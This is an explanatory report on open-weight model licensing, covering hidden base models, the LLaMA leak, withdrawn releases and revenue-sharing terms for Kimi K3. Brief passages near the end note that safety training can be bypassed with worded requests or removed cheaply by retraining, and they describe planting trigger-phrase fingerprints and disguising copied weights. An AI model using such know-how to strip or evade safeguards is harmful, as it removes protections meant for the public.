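A developer who posts as Fynn worked this out within hours by running a proxy, a program that records what passes between an application and the internet. Cursor sends requests to a server, and a request can include the name of the model that should answer it. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that the name Fynn found was "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The first part is plainly Kimi K2.5, and "rl" is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. Fynn's post, which received 2.6 million views, suggested that Cursor "at least rename the model ID". Cursor had blocked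 this kind of interception for its previous model, and it quickly blocked it again.

Moonshot's employees at first reacted angrily, in posts that later disappeared. A blogger's account, *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*, describes several of them posting that Cursor had not asked the company for a licence. BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* adds that they publicly questioned Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, about compliance and payment.

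Lee Robinson, Cursor's head of developer education, confirmed the connection the same day. Robinson said only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base, and Cursor's own training accounted for the rest. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports that Moonshot's official account backed and congratulated Cursor, and described an "authorized commercial partnership" through Fireworks AI, a hosting company. According to BestHub, the dispute lasted less than 24 hours.

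It is harder to tell whether Cursor broke the licence than either the accusations or the congratulations suggest. Like the licence for Kimi K2, this one allows commercial use but requires the most widely used or lucrative products to display the model's name. Critics who thought it barred commercial use were therefore wrong, and Cursor did not breach the public licence merely by failing to approach Moonshot. But Robinson's point about computing does little to help Cursor, because the display rule also covers derivatives of the model.

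Cursor was almost certainly above the revenue threshold of $20 million a month. BestHub relies on the company's $29.3 billion valuation, which doesn't measure revenue. *Cursor's Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* gives Cursor's reported annual revenue as more than $2 billion, or roughly $167 million a month. The article is unsigned and appears on a minor website, but its figure is about eight times the threshold, so it could be badly wrong and Cursor would still be above the threshold.

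That leaves the arrangement with Fireworks. A hosting company cannot normally excuse its customers from a duty they owe to someone else, so if Cursor did not have to display the name, Moonshot must have agreed to this, either in its contract with Fireworks or directly with Cursor. None of the three companies appears to have published such a contract.

The deleted posts have two possible explanations. Moonshot's employees may not have known about an agreement that already covered Cursor. Or Moonshot may have decided, once the story was out, that Cursor was more useful as a partner than an opponent. Moonshot did stand to gain, since a company with billions in revenue had just shown that it considered Kimi good enough to build on. Aman Sanger, another of Cursor's founders, said it was "a miss" to leave Kimi out of the launch post, admitting poor disclosure but not a breach.

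Cursor kept using Kimi K2.5 as the starting point for its next version, Composer 2.5, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

### Rakuten and DeepSeek V3

On 17 March 2026 the Japanese internet company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 free under Apache 2.0. In its announcement, Rakuten (2026) called it Japan's largest high-performance AI model and said that a government programme had paid part of the training cost. In the same announcement, the company credited "the best from the open source community" but did not name DeepSeek.

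Within a day, developers had looked at the configuration file that Rakuten published with the weights. Inference software uses this file to identify the kind of model it is loading. King of Computer Media's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026) reports that the file listed the model type as "deepseek_v3". The model also had the same number of layers (61) and width (7,168) as DeepSeek V3.

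The Taiwanese site says Rakuten removed DeepSeek's MIT licence file and put its own Apache 2.0 licence in its place. After complaints, Rakuten added a NOTICE file acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright. Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), a Chinese article on foreign companies that use Chinese models, gives the same account, but it adds little weight because both may rely on the same online posts. It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether Rakuten deleted the licence or never copied it when uploading its weights to a new page.

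Rakuten did little to correct its description of the model. On the model's Hugging Face page, Rakuten (2026) still repeats the line about the open-source community, names itself as the developer and does not mention DeepSeek. King of Computer Media found no public statement from the company.

If the MIT licence applied, the breach was small and easy to fix. Rakuten could license its own work under Apache 2.0 as long as it included DeepSeek's copyright notice and licence text. The new file would correct the omission if it contained the full MIT text as well as DeepSeek's name.

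The MIT licence may not have applied. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024, and SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025) describes the MIT licence as new with an improved version the following March. None of the accounts identifies which version Rakuten used. If it used the first, it had to meet DeepSeek's earlier terms, and a NOTICE file might not be enough.

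Unlike most people who leave out an MIT notice, Rakuten had a reason to keep quiet about using DeepSeek. The Japanese government had warned its ministries about the risks of DeepSeek, and Toyota, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and SoftBank had banned their employees from using it. A Japanese researcher known as Umiyuki pointed out that Rakuten had credited the French model Mistral 7B as the base of an earlier release. Rakuten may therefore have kept quiet about DeepSeek more because of the subsidy and the politics than because of the licence.

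### How outsiders can identify a hidden base model

In all three episodes, the evidence came from the model's user, who either disclosed the base model or failed to hide it. The users could easily have hidden it better, though in some cases traces would have remained.

| Model | What gave it away | How its makers could have hidden this | What outsiders could still test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | The researchers' own paper | Leave the base model unnamed | Nothing, unless they obtained the model or access to it |
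| Composer 2 | A model name in network traffic | Rename the model or block interception | The service's answers and token counts |
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | A configuration file | Rename the model type and supply new loading code | The published weights |

Published weights are the easiest to test for copying, because anyone can compare them with the suspected original number by number. Training starts from random values, so two models trained separately should have unrelated weights even if their designs are identical. Two unrelated blocks of 7,168 by 7,168 weights, or about 51 million numbers each, will typically have a correlation (a measure of similarity that runs from −1 to 1) within about 0.00014 of zero, which is one divided by the square root of 51 million. Further training usually changes each weight only slightly, so a copied block will usually still have a correlation close to 1 with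 the original.

This is much stronger evidence than a configuration file, which describes only the design. A company can borrow a published design without copying any weights. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, says in its technical documents that its Inkling model takes part of its architecture from DeepSeek V3. In Rakuten's case, the configuration file gave good reason for suspicion, and the later credit to DeepSeek largely confirmed it, but neither account mentions a comparison of the weights.

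The comparison can still go wrong. Someone can disguise a copied model by reordering its internal units. This doesn't change the model's answers, but it defeats a simple number-by-number comparison until the examiner works out the new order. Some small parts, such as the numbers that rescale signals between layers, tend to look alike even in unrelated models, so an examiner who compares only those parts may accuse an innocent developer.

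A hosted model such as Composer 2 is harder to examine because its weights stay on the server. One clue is the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. Different developers' tokenizers cut the same text in different places, and many services report how many tokens each request used. If an investigator sends several hundred strange strings of code, Chinese and emoji to an unnamed model and the token counts match Kimi's every time, the service almost certainly uses Kimi's tokenizer. Developers usually keep the tokenizer when they retrain a model, since the model would need further training to work with a new one. But a match doesn't prove that the model was built from Kimi's weights, because a developer can adopt another company's tokenizer and train its own weights from scratch.

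A developer can also prepare by planting a fingerprint in the model before release, for example by training it to give a peculiar answer to a secret phrase. Anyone who suspects a service of using the model can then try the phrase. Composer 2 would have been a hard test of whether a fingerprint survives further training, because Cursor said that three quarters of the computing used to train it came after Kimi.

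A fingerprint cannot establish whether the user had permission. In September 2026 the Saudi company HUMAIN introduced a model called HUMAIN M3, which it described as "100% Saudi". According to Huxiu, readers noticed that it was the same size as MiniMax M3, a Chinese model with 428 billion weights, and Sultan Alfaifi, who had announced HUMAIN's model, then explained that it was based on MiniMax's. HUMAIN's official release, quoted in TMTPost's *免费的代价*, calls the model "commissioned by HUMAIN and delivered by MiniMax". The slogan was misleading, but MiniMax had made the model for HUMAIN, so finding MiniMax's weights in it would not have shown anything improper.

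Huxiu is also too quick to treat any similarity between models as a sign that a company is disguising a copy. It reports that at least three of the five finalists in a South Korean competition to build a national model used Chinese open models. Its evidence includes similar code in SK Telecom's entry and a Z.AI copyright notice in Upstage's. But similar code does not show that anyone copied weights, and a company that reuses permissively licensed code is supposed to keep the copyright notice.

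### Why publicity worked where nobody sued

People outside Moonshot and DeepSeek found the evidence and posted it, which attracted public attention, so neither company had to investigate. Cursor admitted the connection within hours, and Rakuten had added its notice by the time King of Computer Media reported the story on 20 March, three days after the release. A lawsuit would have taken months or years, and public criticism requires neither a copyright nor a contract.

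Publicity also happened to supply the credit that these two licences require. Millions of people read that Composer 2 came from Kimi, which probably brought Moonshot more recognition than a line in Cursor's interface would have. A court might have ordered Cursor to display the name, but it would have struggled to set damages for the omission.

The licences still mattered because they gave critics a specific rule to cite, such as a revenue threshold or a requirement to include a certain file. Critics could then accuse a company of breaching a licence, not just of discourtesy. Companies that sell to programmers have good reason to fear that accusation, whether or not a court would uphold it.

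But public pressure depends on public interest. Cursor and Rakuten were well-known companies that had presented a model as their own achievement, and the models' Chinese origin made the cases more newsworthy. The audits of Hugging Face and GitHub found thousands of missing notices, most of them in projects that newspapers would not cover. Rakuten's model itself got little use after the scandal, with 81 downloads in a month on its Hugging Face page. Some large companies may also have hidden a base model more carefully and never been caught.

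Public criticism has the least effect on people who do not depend on the public's good opinion. Reuters named two of the ChatBIT researchers and their institutions, and nobody from the institutions responded. William Hannas of Georgetown University, asked whether the United States could keep China "out of the cookie jar", said he did not see how. People who anonymously make sexual images of others also have no public reputation to protect.

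Public outcry is also a poor way to collect money. Moonshot's employees had asked Cursor about payment, but any money Moonshot received would have come through the arrangement with Fireworks rather than from the outcry. Four months later Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a licence that requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement before they sell access to the model.

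## Can a developer take back a released model?

Moonshot could set stricter terms for Kimi K3, but it could not recall the copies of Kimi K2.5 that people had already downloaded. A developer can send an email ending someone's permission to use a model, but to remove the model from circulation, it would have to find every copy and persuade or force each holder to delete it.

### What termination requires

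If Meta terminates their Llama licence, users must stop using the model and delete it. They do not have to prove that they have done so, and the licence gives Meta no right to inspect their computers.

The duty is broader in Google's terms for the earlier Gemma models, and covers every copy and derivative in the user's "possession or control". Suppose a company alters one of these models and sells it to a hospital. If Google terminates the company's licence, the company must delete its own copies and stop selling the model, but it no longer controls the hospital's copy. Google would have to deal with the hospital separately, and it may not know that the hospital has the model.

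Some licences do not require even users who break the terms to delete the model. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the licence for the original Stable Diffusion, grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence, subject to its other terms. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page has no termination clause. Users who break these licences may lose the permission they were granted if a court treats the broken term as a condition.

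Developers also have poor records of who holds their models. Meta made people request access to Llama 2 and sent them download links that expired after 24 hours. Meta therefore knew who had asked for the model, but it could not keep a list of everyone who has it, because the licence lets recipients pass copies on and many post altered versions under other names.

The lawyer Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, thinks no licence can return all the control that developers give up by releasing their work. A credible legal threat can deter people who have something to lose and whom the developer can find. Against anyone else, a lawsuit may achieve little more than a court-ordered promise to stop. Mitchell also finds it unclear who could enforce the Open RAIL-M licence against someone who got the model indirectly. If one organisation releases a model, a second improves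 it, and a user of the improved version harasses someone, the licence does not settle whether either organisation or the victim can sue.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It offered them only to researchers who applied for access and agreed to a non-commercial licence. A week later someone posted a link to all four models on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

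The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also share pieces of it with one another. No central server holds the file, so it stays available for as long as anyone keeps sharing it. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak, but said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

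The leaker had accidentally included the personal download link that Meta had sent them, and it still worked. Shawn Presser, an AI researcher, noticed this and posted *llama-dl*, a short program that used the link, on GitHub under the username shawwn. It downloaded all four models, about 235 gigabytes, in 98 minutes, whereas the torrent took about six hours. Meta closed the link within a couple of hours. Presser then put the files on another company's storage service and changed the program to download them from there.

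Once other people had copies of the files, Meta needed help from the companies that ran the websites where users posted them. Under US copyright law, a website is not liable for infringing material its users post if it removes the material after the copyright owner sends a notice. Websites therefore usually comply without deciding whether the complaint is right.

Meta sent its first takedown requests in early March. Vice quotes a staff message about one of them. The message describes a "published model" as an unauthorised distribution of Meta's property. Vice attributes the message to GitHub, but Clement Delangue, who posted it, runs Hugging Face, so the request probably concerned a copy of the weights on Hugging Face. Hugging Face removed the copies that Meta identified.

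Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), sent to GitHub on 20 March, named one project, Presser's llama-dl. It also claimed, based on a sample, that all or most of the project's forks infringed to the same extent. A fork is a user's own copy of a GitHub project, which GitHub keeps linked to the original. Because of this claim, and because the project and its forks numbered more than 100, GitHub applied the notice to all 403.

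The 403 copies removed were of Presser's project, which contained a program for downloading LLaMA's weights but not the weights themselves. Removing them made LLaMA less convenient to get, but did not delete the files on the storage service, the torrents or people's computers. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* had already found the model on several torrents in early March.

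The notice also relied on Meta's doubtful claim to copyright in the weights. A user who disputes a takedown can send a counter notice, and the website may then restore the material unless the complainant goes to court. A counter notice could have made Meta choose between letting the program return and asking a judge to rule on its copyright. The llama-dl page later became readable again at its old address, though it is unclear why.

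GitHub's rule can affect far more than 403 projects. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published a file that let anyone reconstruct the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that GitHub disabled a network of more than 8,100 projects after Anthropic complained. A takedown can quickly remove copies from a popular website, but not those that people have saved elsewhere.

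Meta's restrictions on LLaMA most affected the people who wanted to respect them. *Runaway LLaMA* notes that Stanford researchers had retrained LLaMA to make Alpaca, and held back its weights while they talked to Meta. People who had downloaded the torrent had no reason to wait for permission. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now in "the worst place of all", because it was still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it.

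In June 2023 the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, and asked what it had done to track copies, including any takedown notices and cease-and-desist letters. Meta had already said that the leak would not end its open research releases, according to Fortune (2023). Six weeks after the letter, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download.

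### Two releases that developers withdrew

Meta had never intended LLaMA for the general public. Runway and Microsoft, by contrast, each published a model and then removed it.

Runway hosted the official copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face until the end of August 2024. The image generator was trained on data from LAION, and researchers had found links to images of child sexual abuse in LAION's collection. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that LAION had cleaned its data. David Thiel, a Stanford researcher who had written about the problem, said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce such images. Runway removed its copy the same week, calling this a "planned deprecation" of models that nobody had been actively maintaining. It did not mention child abuse.

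Another copy of Stable Diffusion v1.5 was online within about nine days of Runway withdrawing the model. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page belongs to a community group with one listed member, who last updated the model on 7 September 2024. The page shows 2.36 million downloads, which can include repeated downloads by software. Another user, ZXC172, posted what they called an archival copy, titled *Stable Diffusion v1.5*. Runway would have had little basis for objecting to either copy, because the licence lets anyone share the model if they pass on the licence's terms.

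Runway's deletion of the official Stable Diffusion v1.5 page mainly caused trouble for people whose software looked for the model at its old address. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, aki0327 complained that they could not see or accept the licence agreement, and so could not download the model. Another user recommended the community copy, which had the same content. The model remained easy to find, but newcomers had lost a place where they would see its terms.

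It can also be unclear who has the right to withdraw a model. In an earlier dispute over the same page, someone acting on behalf of Stability AI, another company involved in Stable Diffusion, had asked Hugging Face to take the model down. In *Legal issue(s)*, a public discussion of the request, Hugging Face replied that it did not know what agreements existed between Stability AI and Runway. It marked the page as possibly disputed and waited for a formal legal request. The model stayed up until Runway removed it in 2024.

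Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM-2 in April 2024, then deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours because they had forgotten a required check for toxic output. In an apology quoted by Android Authority, they explained that they had not released a model for months and were unfamiliar with the new process.

Several people had already downloaded WizardLM-2 and re-uploaded it, and 404 Media concluded that removing it from the internet was effectively impossible. The hosting company OctoAI had also put the model online and kept offering it after Microsoft withdrew it. That week, OctoAI published results for the model from toxicity testing, which Microsoft had missed.

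These two cases probably make withdrawal look less effective than it is for an ordinary model. People copied Stable Diffusion and WizardLM-2, and journalists wrote about them, because both models had attracted a lot of attention. If a developer deletes a model that only twenty people have downloaded, perhaps nobody will upload it again or write about its disappearance.

A model's size may also help a developer take it back. The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Downloading them would take only about eleven hours at the speed Presser achieved with LLaMA, but running the model is much harder, so most people who want to use it rent access. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven providers on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosts. Moonshot could reach a large share of the model's users by writing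 to a few such providers, although its licence does not oblige them to delete anything.

### Restricting a model "remotely or otherwise"

Some early model licences give the developer a power that sounds like a recall. In Stable Diffusion's licence, CompVis reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that breaks the licence. CompVis may also update the model electronically or change the model's output through updates. Users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version.

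Google's terms for its earlier Gemma models have similar wording. The terms, last revised in April 2026, let Google restrict any use that it "reasonably believes" violates the agreement, so it does not have to prove a violation first. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of licence texts, includes a later RAIL that also keeps the words "remotely or otherwise".

None of these licences explains how a developer would do this. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a guide to a closely related licence, mentions the clause as one possible response to misuse but gives no method. It leaves enforcement to each developer and suggests that the restrictions deter people even when unenforced, because enforcement always remains possible.

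A file of weights cannot restrict its own use, so any remote restriction would have to work through the software that loads the weights.

A developer could block some careless users from running a released model. Kimi K3, for example, comes with custom loading code, which the popular software library Transformers can download from the model's page and run if the user agrees. Unless the user has chosen a fixed version, the library normally checks for newer files when it loads a model. The developer could therefore upload code that stops the model from loading, and some users would receive it the next time they started their software.

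A general shutdown would be a crude way to enforce a licence, because the developer doesn't know which users are fraudsters and would affect law-abiding ones too. Anyone could avoid it by keeping the old files, working offline or loading the weights with different software. A fraudster who knew about the shutdown would probably do so at once, while a small business might find its product had stopped working for no apparent reason.

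A developer could encrypt the weights and make each user's computer request a key before running them. But the computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and a person who controls the computer can usually save the decrypted copy. Special hardware might make this harder, but a model that worked only on such hardware would no longer be open-weight in any useful sense.

The words "or otherwise" may be more useful to Google than "remotely", because its terms cover models that other companies host. Google could ask a hosting company to block a customer and cite the clause if the company hesitated. The clause might also help a developer that did disable someone's copy, because a user who had accepted the terms would find it harder to complain.

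The duty to use the latest version of Stable Diffusion has the same practical problem. CompVis cannot see which version a person runs, and the licence does not define "reasonable efforts". Download figures for the community copy of version 1.5 suggest that many people kept using an old version.

### What a developer can still control

A developer has much more control over its next model than over one it has already released. Moonshot's stricter terms for large hosting companies apply to Kimi K3 but not to Kimi K2, so a company that dislikes the new terms can keep using the older model.

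A developer can also stop publishing weights. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 but offered its successor, GPT-3, only through an API. Withholding new weights gives a developer influence over users who need the newest model, but little over those satisfied with an older one. ZXC172 describes Stable Diffusion 1.5 as several generations out of date, yet people still download it.

Developers also keep their trademarks. Under the Llama licence, Meta allows people to use the name "Llama" only as its credit and naming rules require, and the reputation that the name gains belongs to Meta. If Meta terminates a company's licence, the company loses that permission. Unlike a contract claim, a trademark claim can succeed against someone who never accepted the licence. It also does not depend on copyright in the weights.

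A trademark protects a model's name, but the model works just as well under a different one. A company can usually say truthfully that its product derives from Llama, or it can avoid the name. OctoAI listed WizardLM-2 as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the Mistral model that Microsoft had altered. OctoAI chose that name because it expected to replace the model with better versions, but a company could also rename a model to hide its origin.

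A developer can use the official download page to exert some influence over people who do not yet have the model. It can require an application, show the licence, post warnings and make a corrected version the one most newcomers find. Runway gave up this influence when it deleted its page, and the owner of the community copy gained some of it. A developer that wants people to stop using a flawed model might do better to keep the page, remove the weights and direct visitors to a safer replacement.

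Technical support can matter to a business that needs help running a large model or wants early access to the next one. Moonshot also has some influence over companies that host Kimi K3. Customers who use the model through its "certified inference partners" do not have to meet the licence's credit and hosting requirements. Moonshot decides which companies to certify, so a hosting company that wants to offer this exemption has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

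For a popular model, however, outsiders can often provide the support without the developer's help. Within days of the LLaMA leak, a user had improved the model's poor results by changing the settings that Meta's software used to choose each word. Others got the largest model running on a single graphics processor and a smaller one on a laptop.

The behaviour a developer trains into a model goes wherever the weights go. A copy of Llama 2-Chat from a stranger still refuses many dangerous requests, even if the new owner has never seen the licence. The original LLaMA had little such training. The senators complained that it would write a note pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, whereas ChatGPT refused.

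Trained-in behaviour persists until someone retrains the model or otherwise alters its weights, though users can sometimes get around it with carefully worded requests. Lermen and colleagues showed that retraining can remove it cheaply, so it mostly restrains people who lack the skill or motivation to retrain the model or look for a version that someone else has altered. Harmful abilities persist in the same way. Although LAION could clean its data and Runway could delete its page, every surviving copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 retains the abilities it learned from the old images.

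## When do large companies comply or pay?

Large companies face the question of payment mainly when they sell access to other developers' models. They can earn millions of dollars from a model they downloaded for free, and both Meta and Moonshot have sought a share.

### Companies above Meta's user cap

Meta does not list the companies above its cap of 700 million monthly users or say which of them have asked for a licence. At least Google, Apple, Microsoft, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance were over the cap, according to their own figures from around June 2023, the month that counts for Llama 2. Snap had announced 750 million monthly users for Snapchat that February, so it was only just above the cap. Amazon publishes no comparable figure but probably exceeds the cap too.

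Most of these companies compete with Meta in social media, advertising or AI, so the cap lets Meta block a few rivals from using its models and affects almost no one else. Even Spotify fell below the cap for Llama 4. It reported 678 million monthly users at the end of March 2025, the month that counts for that version. Spotify passed 700 million later that year but can keep using Llama 4 under the standard licence.

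Meta has also used the cap to make deals. Microsoft was its launch partner for Llama 2, and by the end of 2023 Amazon and Google also offered the model to their cloud customers. In July 2023, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that companies like these three, which would resell access to Llama, should give Meta part of the revenue, though this would probably be a small sum at first.

A year later Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to AI models was not Meta's business model, but Meta does seem to earn some money from companies that host Llama. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of writers accuse the company of training Llama on pirated books. In a filing that became public in March 2025, their lawyers wrote that Meta gets a percentage of the revenue these hosts earn from Llama's users. The lawyers had an interest in showing that Meta profits from the model, but their statement fits what Zuckerberg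 had told investors.

The filing did not name the hosts that pay or give the percentage. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are the most likely to pay, because they needed Meta's permission. A smaller host can sell access to Llama under the standard licence without paying Meta, although it might agree to share revenue in return for technical help.

### Who needs an agreement for Kimi K3?

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 asked the owners of very successful products only to display the model's name. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and that model's licence also requires most hosting companies to negotiate. Moonshot no longer calls the licence "Modified MIT", and Willison credits the company for describing the model as open-weight rather than open source.

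The new requirement applies to companies with a "Model as a Service" business. Moonshot AI defines this as giving third parties access to a language model that gives them "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data", for example through an API. If a company or any of its affiliates runs such a business, and the group's total revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, the company must sign a separate agreement before using K3 for any commercial purpose.

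The $20 million threshold, or about $1.7 million a month, includes revenue from everything the group sells. The display rule instead keeps K2's limits for a single product, which are $20 million in monthly revenue or 100 million monthly users. Any 12 months count towards the $20 million threshold, so a company that has passed it once apparently stays above it even if its revenue later falls. A hosting start-up can begin without an agreement and need one as it grows, which cannot happen under Meta's cap.

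In the view of the technology blog Interconnected, the threshold is "comically low" and almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) puts the annual recurring revenue of Together AI and Fireworks AI, two of the best-known hosts of open-weight models, at over $1 billion each, or more than 50 times the threshold.

Moonshot's definition leaves out companies that merely relay requests to models hosted by others, and finished products in which the model only powers particular features. The second exclusion probably covers a coding program such as Cursor. Neither the agreement nor the display rule applies to internal use, or to anyone who uses K3 through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners. The table shows how these rules apply to some invented users.

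| User of Kimi K3 | Separate agreement | Display "Kimi K3" |
|---|---|---|
| A bank whose staff use it only for internal analysis | No | No |
| A hosting start-up with $5 million in annual revenue | No | No |
| A hosting company with $1 billion in annual revenue | Yes | If the service passes either size limit |
| A coding app that earns $100 million a month and runs the model itself | Probably not | Yes |
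| The same app, renting the model from a certified partner | No | No |
| An online shop whose parent company also sells access to models | Yes | If the shop passes either size limit |

The online shop needs an agreement even if its parent company hosts only other developers' models, because the licence restricts every commercial use of K3 within a group that sells access to any language model.

"Internal use" excludes any use that makes the model's output available to third parties, so the bank would lose the exemption if it used K3 to write letters to its customers. It would still need no agreement, because it does not sell access to models. Amazon does sell access, so it might need Moonshot's consent if its programmers ran K3 themselves and put the resulting code into a product for customers.

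Moonshot drafted the new requirement more carefully than K2's display rule, listing it among the numbered conditions on the permission. This helps only if copyright covers the weights. Otherwise Moonshot needs a contract, and the licence has no clause like Meta's that treats using the model as accepting the terms. The licence also sets no price. Moonshot might have a weak case against a host that downloaded K3 and ignored the licence.

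### Hosting companies sign up

Most of the seven providers that Willison found on OpenRouter at K3's release charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. By late August more than ten companies offered the model, according to *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, an analysis by Tencent's news service that the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 republished. Tencent is an investor in Moonshot.

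According to the article, many of the companies that host K3 run it on their own machines rather than reselling access to someone else's copy. Modal worked with Moonshot and the makers of vLLM, an inference program, to support K3 from the first day. DigitalOcean chose the hardware, tuned the software and checked its results against Moonshot's benchmarks. Together AI announced a partnership with Moonshot and sells reserved capacity for Kimi models, promising 99% uptime.

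These companies cooperate with Moonshot, but they may not all pay it. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Moonshot had signed revenue-sharing agreements with some smaller cloud platforms, without naming them. Chinasoft, a Chinese technology services company, had announced such an agreement in July but did not disclose the revenue split. The Jerusalem Post carried the Reuters report as *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon*.

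Hosts charge similar prices for K3, even though they have different costs and could set their own prices for a model they downloaded. The Tencent article therefore suggests that Moonshot has some influence over how they sell it, but acknowledges that there is no evidence of price-fixing. DigitalOcean charges slightly less than Moonshot, and hosts may instead have copied Moonshot's published price.

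Databricks, a large data company, offers Moonshot's Kimi models under customer terms that go beyond the public licence. Customers may not use the models or their output to build a competing product, and Databricks may suspend anyone it reasonably suspects of breaking the rules. The public K3 licence does not ban competing products. The most likely explanation is that Moonshot asked for the ban in a private agreement, but Databricks publishes no such agreement and does not specify which Kimi models its terms cover.

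If so, Moonshot obtained through a host something it did not demand from the general public. Databricks can also enforce the ban by closing an account, without testing the ban in court.

### Talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google

Moonshot was also seeking up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3-related services, according to the three people who spoke to Reuters in August. They described the talks as early and uncertain. One said the unresolved issues included how to divide the revenue, what data Moonshot could see, and how to audit the number of tokens sold. All three cloud companies declined to comment.

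Working out how much revenue came from K3 is harder for a large cloud company than for a specialist such as Together AI, because large cloud companies often sell many services in one discounted contract. Suppose a customer buys services with a list price of $12.5 million, including $1 million of K3, and pays $10 million for everything. If the cloud company counts K3 at its list price, Moonshot's 30% share is $300,000. If it applies the 20% discount equally to every service, K3's revenue is $800,000 and Moonshot's share is $240,000.

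Moonshot cannot see how many tokens a host processes, so it must trust the host's count or ask for records. The host has promised to protect its customers' data and may not want a supplier looking through its systems. An audit could use daily totals without revealing customers' questions, but Moonshot would then have to trust those totals.

By early December, no agreement with any of the three was public. In late November, Sacra's *Moonshot AI*, a page for investors, still described the 30% as a negotiating position. US officials had also threatened to put Moonshot on a trade blacklist, which gave the cloud companies another reason to hesitate.

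Microsoft's customers can use K3 anyway, through Microsoft's AI platform, with Fireworks running the model. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported this three days after the weights came out. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *FW-Kimi-K3*, calls the service a "Non-Microsoft Product" and warns that customer data will leave Microsoft's systems.

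Microsoft had sold an earlier Kimi model itself. Microsoft's *Kimi-K2.7-Code* advertises that model, in a version dated June 2026, as managed by Microsoft with "no third-party dependencies". Amazon also hosted an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, which it added in February, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026).

The timing suggests that the new licence led Microsoft to leave the hosting to Fireworks. If Fireworks is a certified partner, customers who use K3 through it are exempt, and Microsoft can offer the model without its own agreement. But Fireworks serves more than 20 open models through Microsoft's platform, so the arrangement may have had little to do with K3. Microsoft may also have preferred not to find the hardware to run the model.

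Amazon can also earn money from K3 by renting out the computers that run it. HKU SPACE's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS* reproduces a guide by Amazon staff that explains how customers can download K3 from Hugging Face and run it themselves on rented Amazon machines. Moonshot could argue that Amazon is using K3 commercially, but on the more natural reading of the licence, only the customer would need an agreement, and only if it sells access to models.

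### Why sign if the licence may not be enforceable?

A hosting company cannot easily hide which model it sells, because it has to advertise the model to attract customers. Moonshot can find most of the major hosts on OpenRouter, but it could never contact all the programmers who omit a model's licence on GitHub.

Few companies host K3 because it is so large. It uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, but a different token may need different weights, so a host has to keep all of them, 1.56 terabytes in total, in fast memory. According to the Amazon guide, this takes a machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips, which customers must reserve in advance. Sacra reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, presumably so that a host can serve many customers efficiently.

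Moonshot can also help a host earn money sooner. It first offered K3 on 16 July, only through its own platform, and published the weights 11 days later. A partner that gets technical details or a test copy during that period can have its service ready when the weights come out. Other hosts can download K3 the same day, but they may need extra time to make it run reliably. The advantage is probably days or weeks, since Amazon's guide relies on vLLM software that anyone can download.

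A good relationship with the developer may matter more for the next release. According to the Tencent article, Together AI's partnership covers Moonshot's future open-weight models as well as K3. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and promised to publish its weights on 4 November. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to become the leading open-weight model once the weights were out. A host that had refused to sign for K3 might have had no help from Moonshot three months later.

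Moonshot needs the hosts as well. Interconnected notes that Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups during the rush to try K3 because it was short of computing power. Some customers also refuse to send confidential data to a Chinese company and would use K3 only on an American host. If Moonshot drove away a large host, it might lose customers it could not serve itself.

### What signing costs a host

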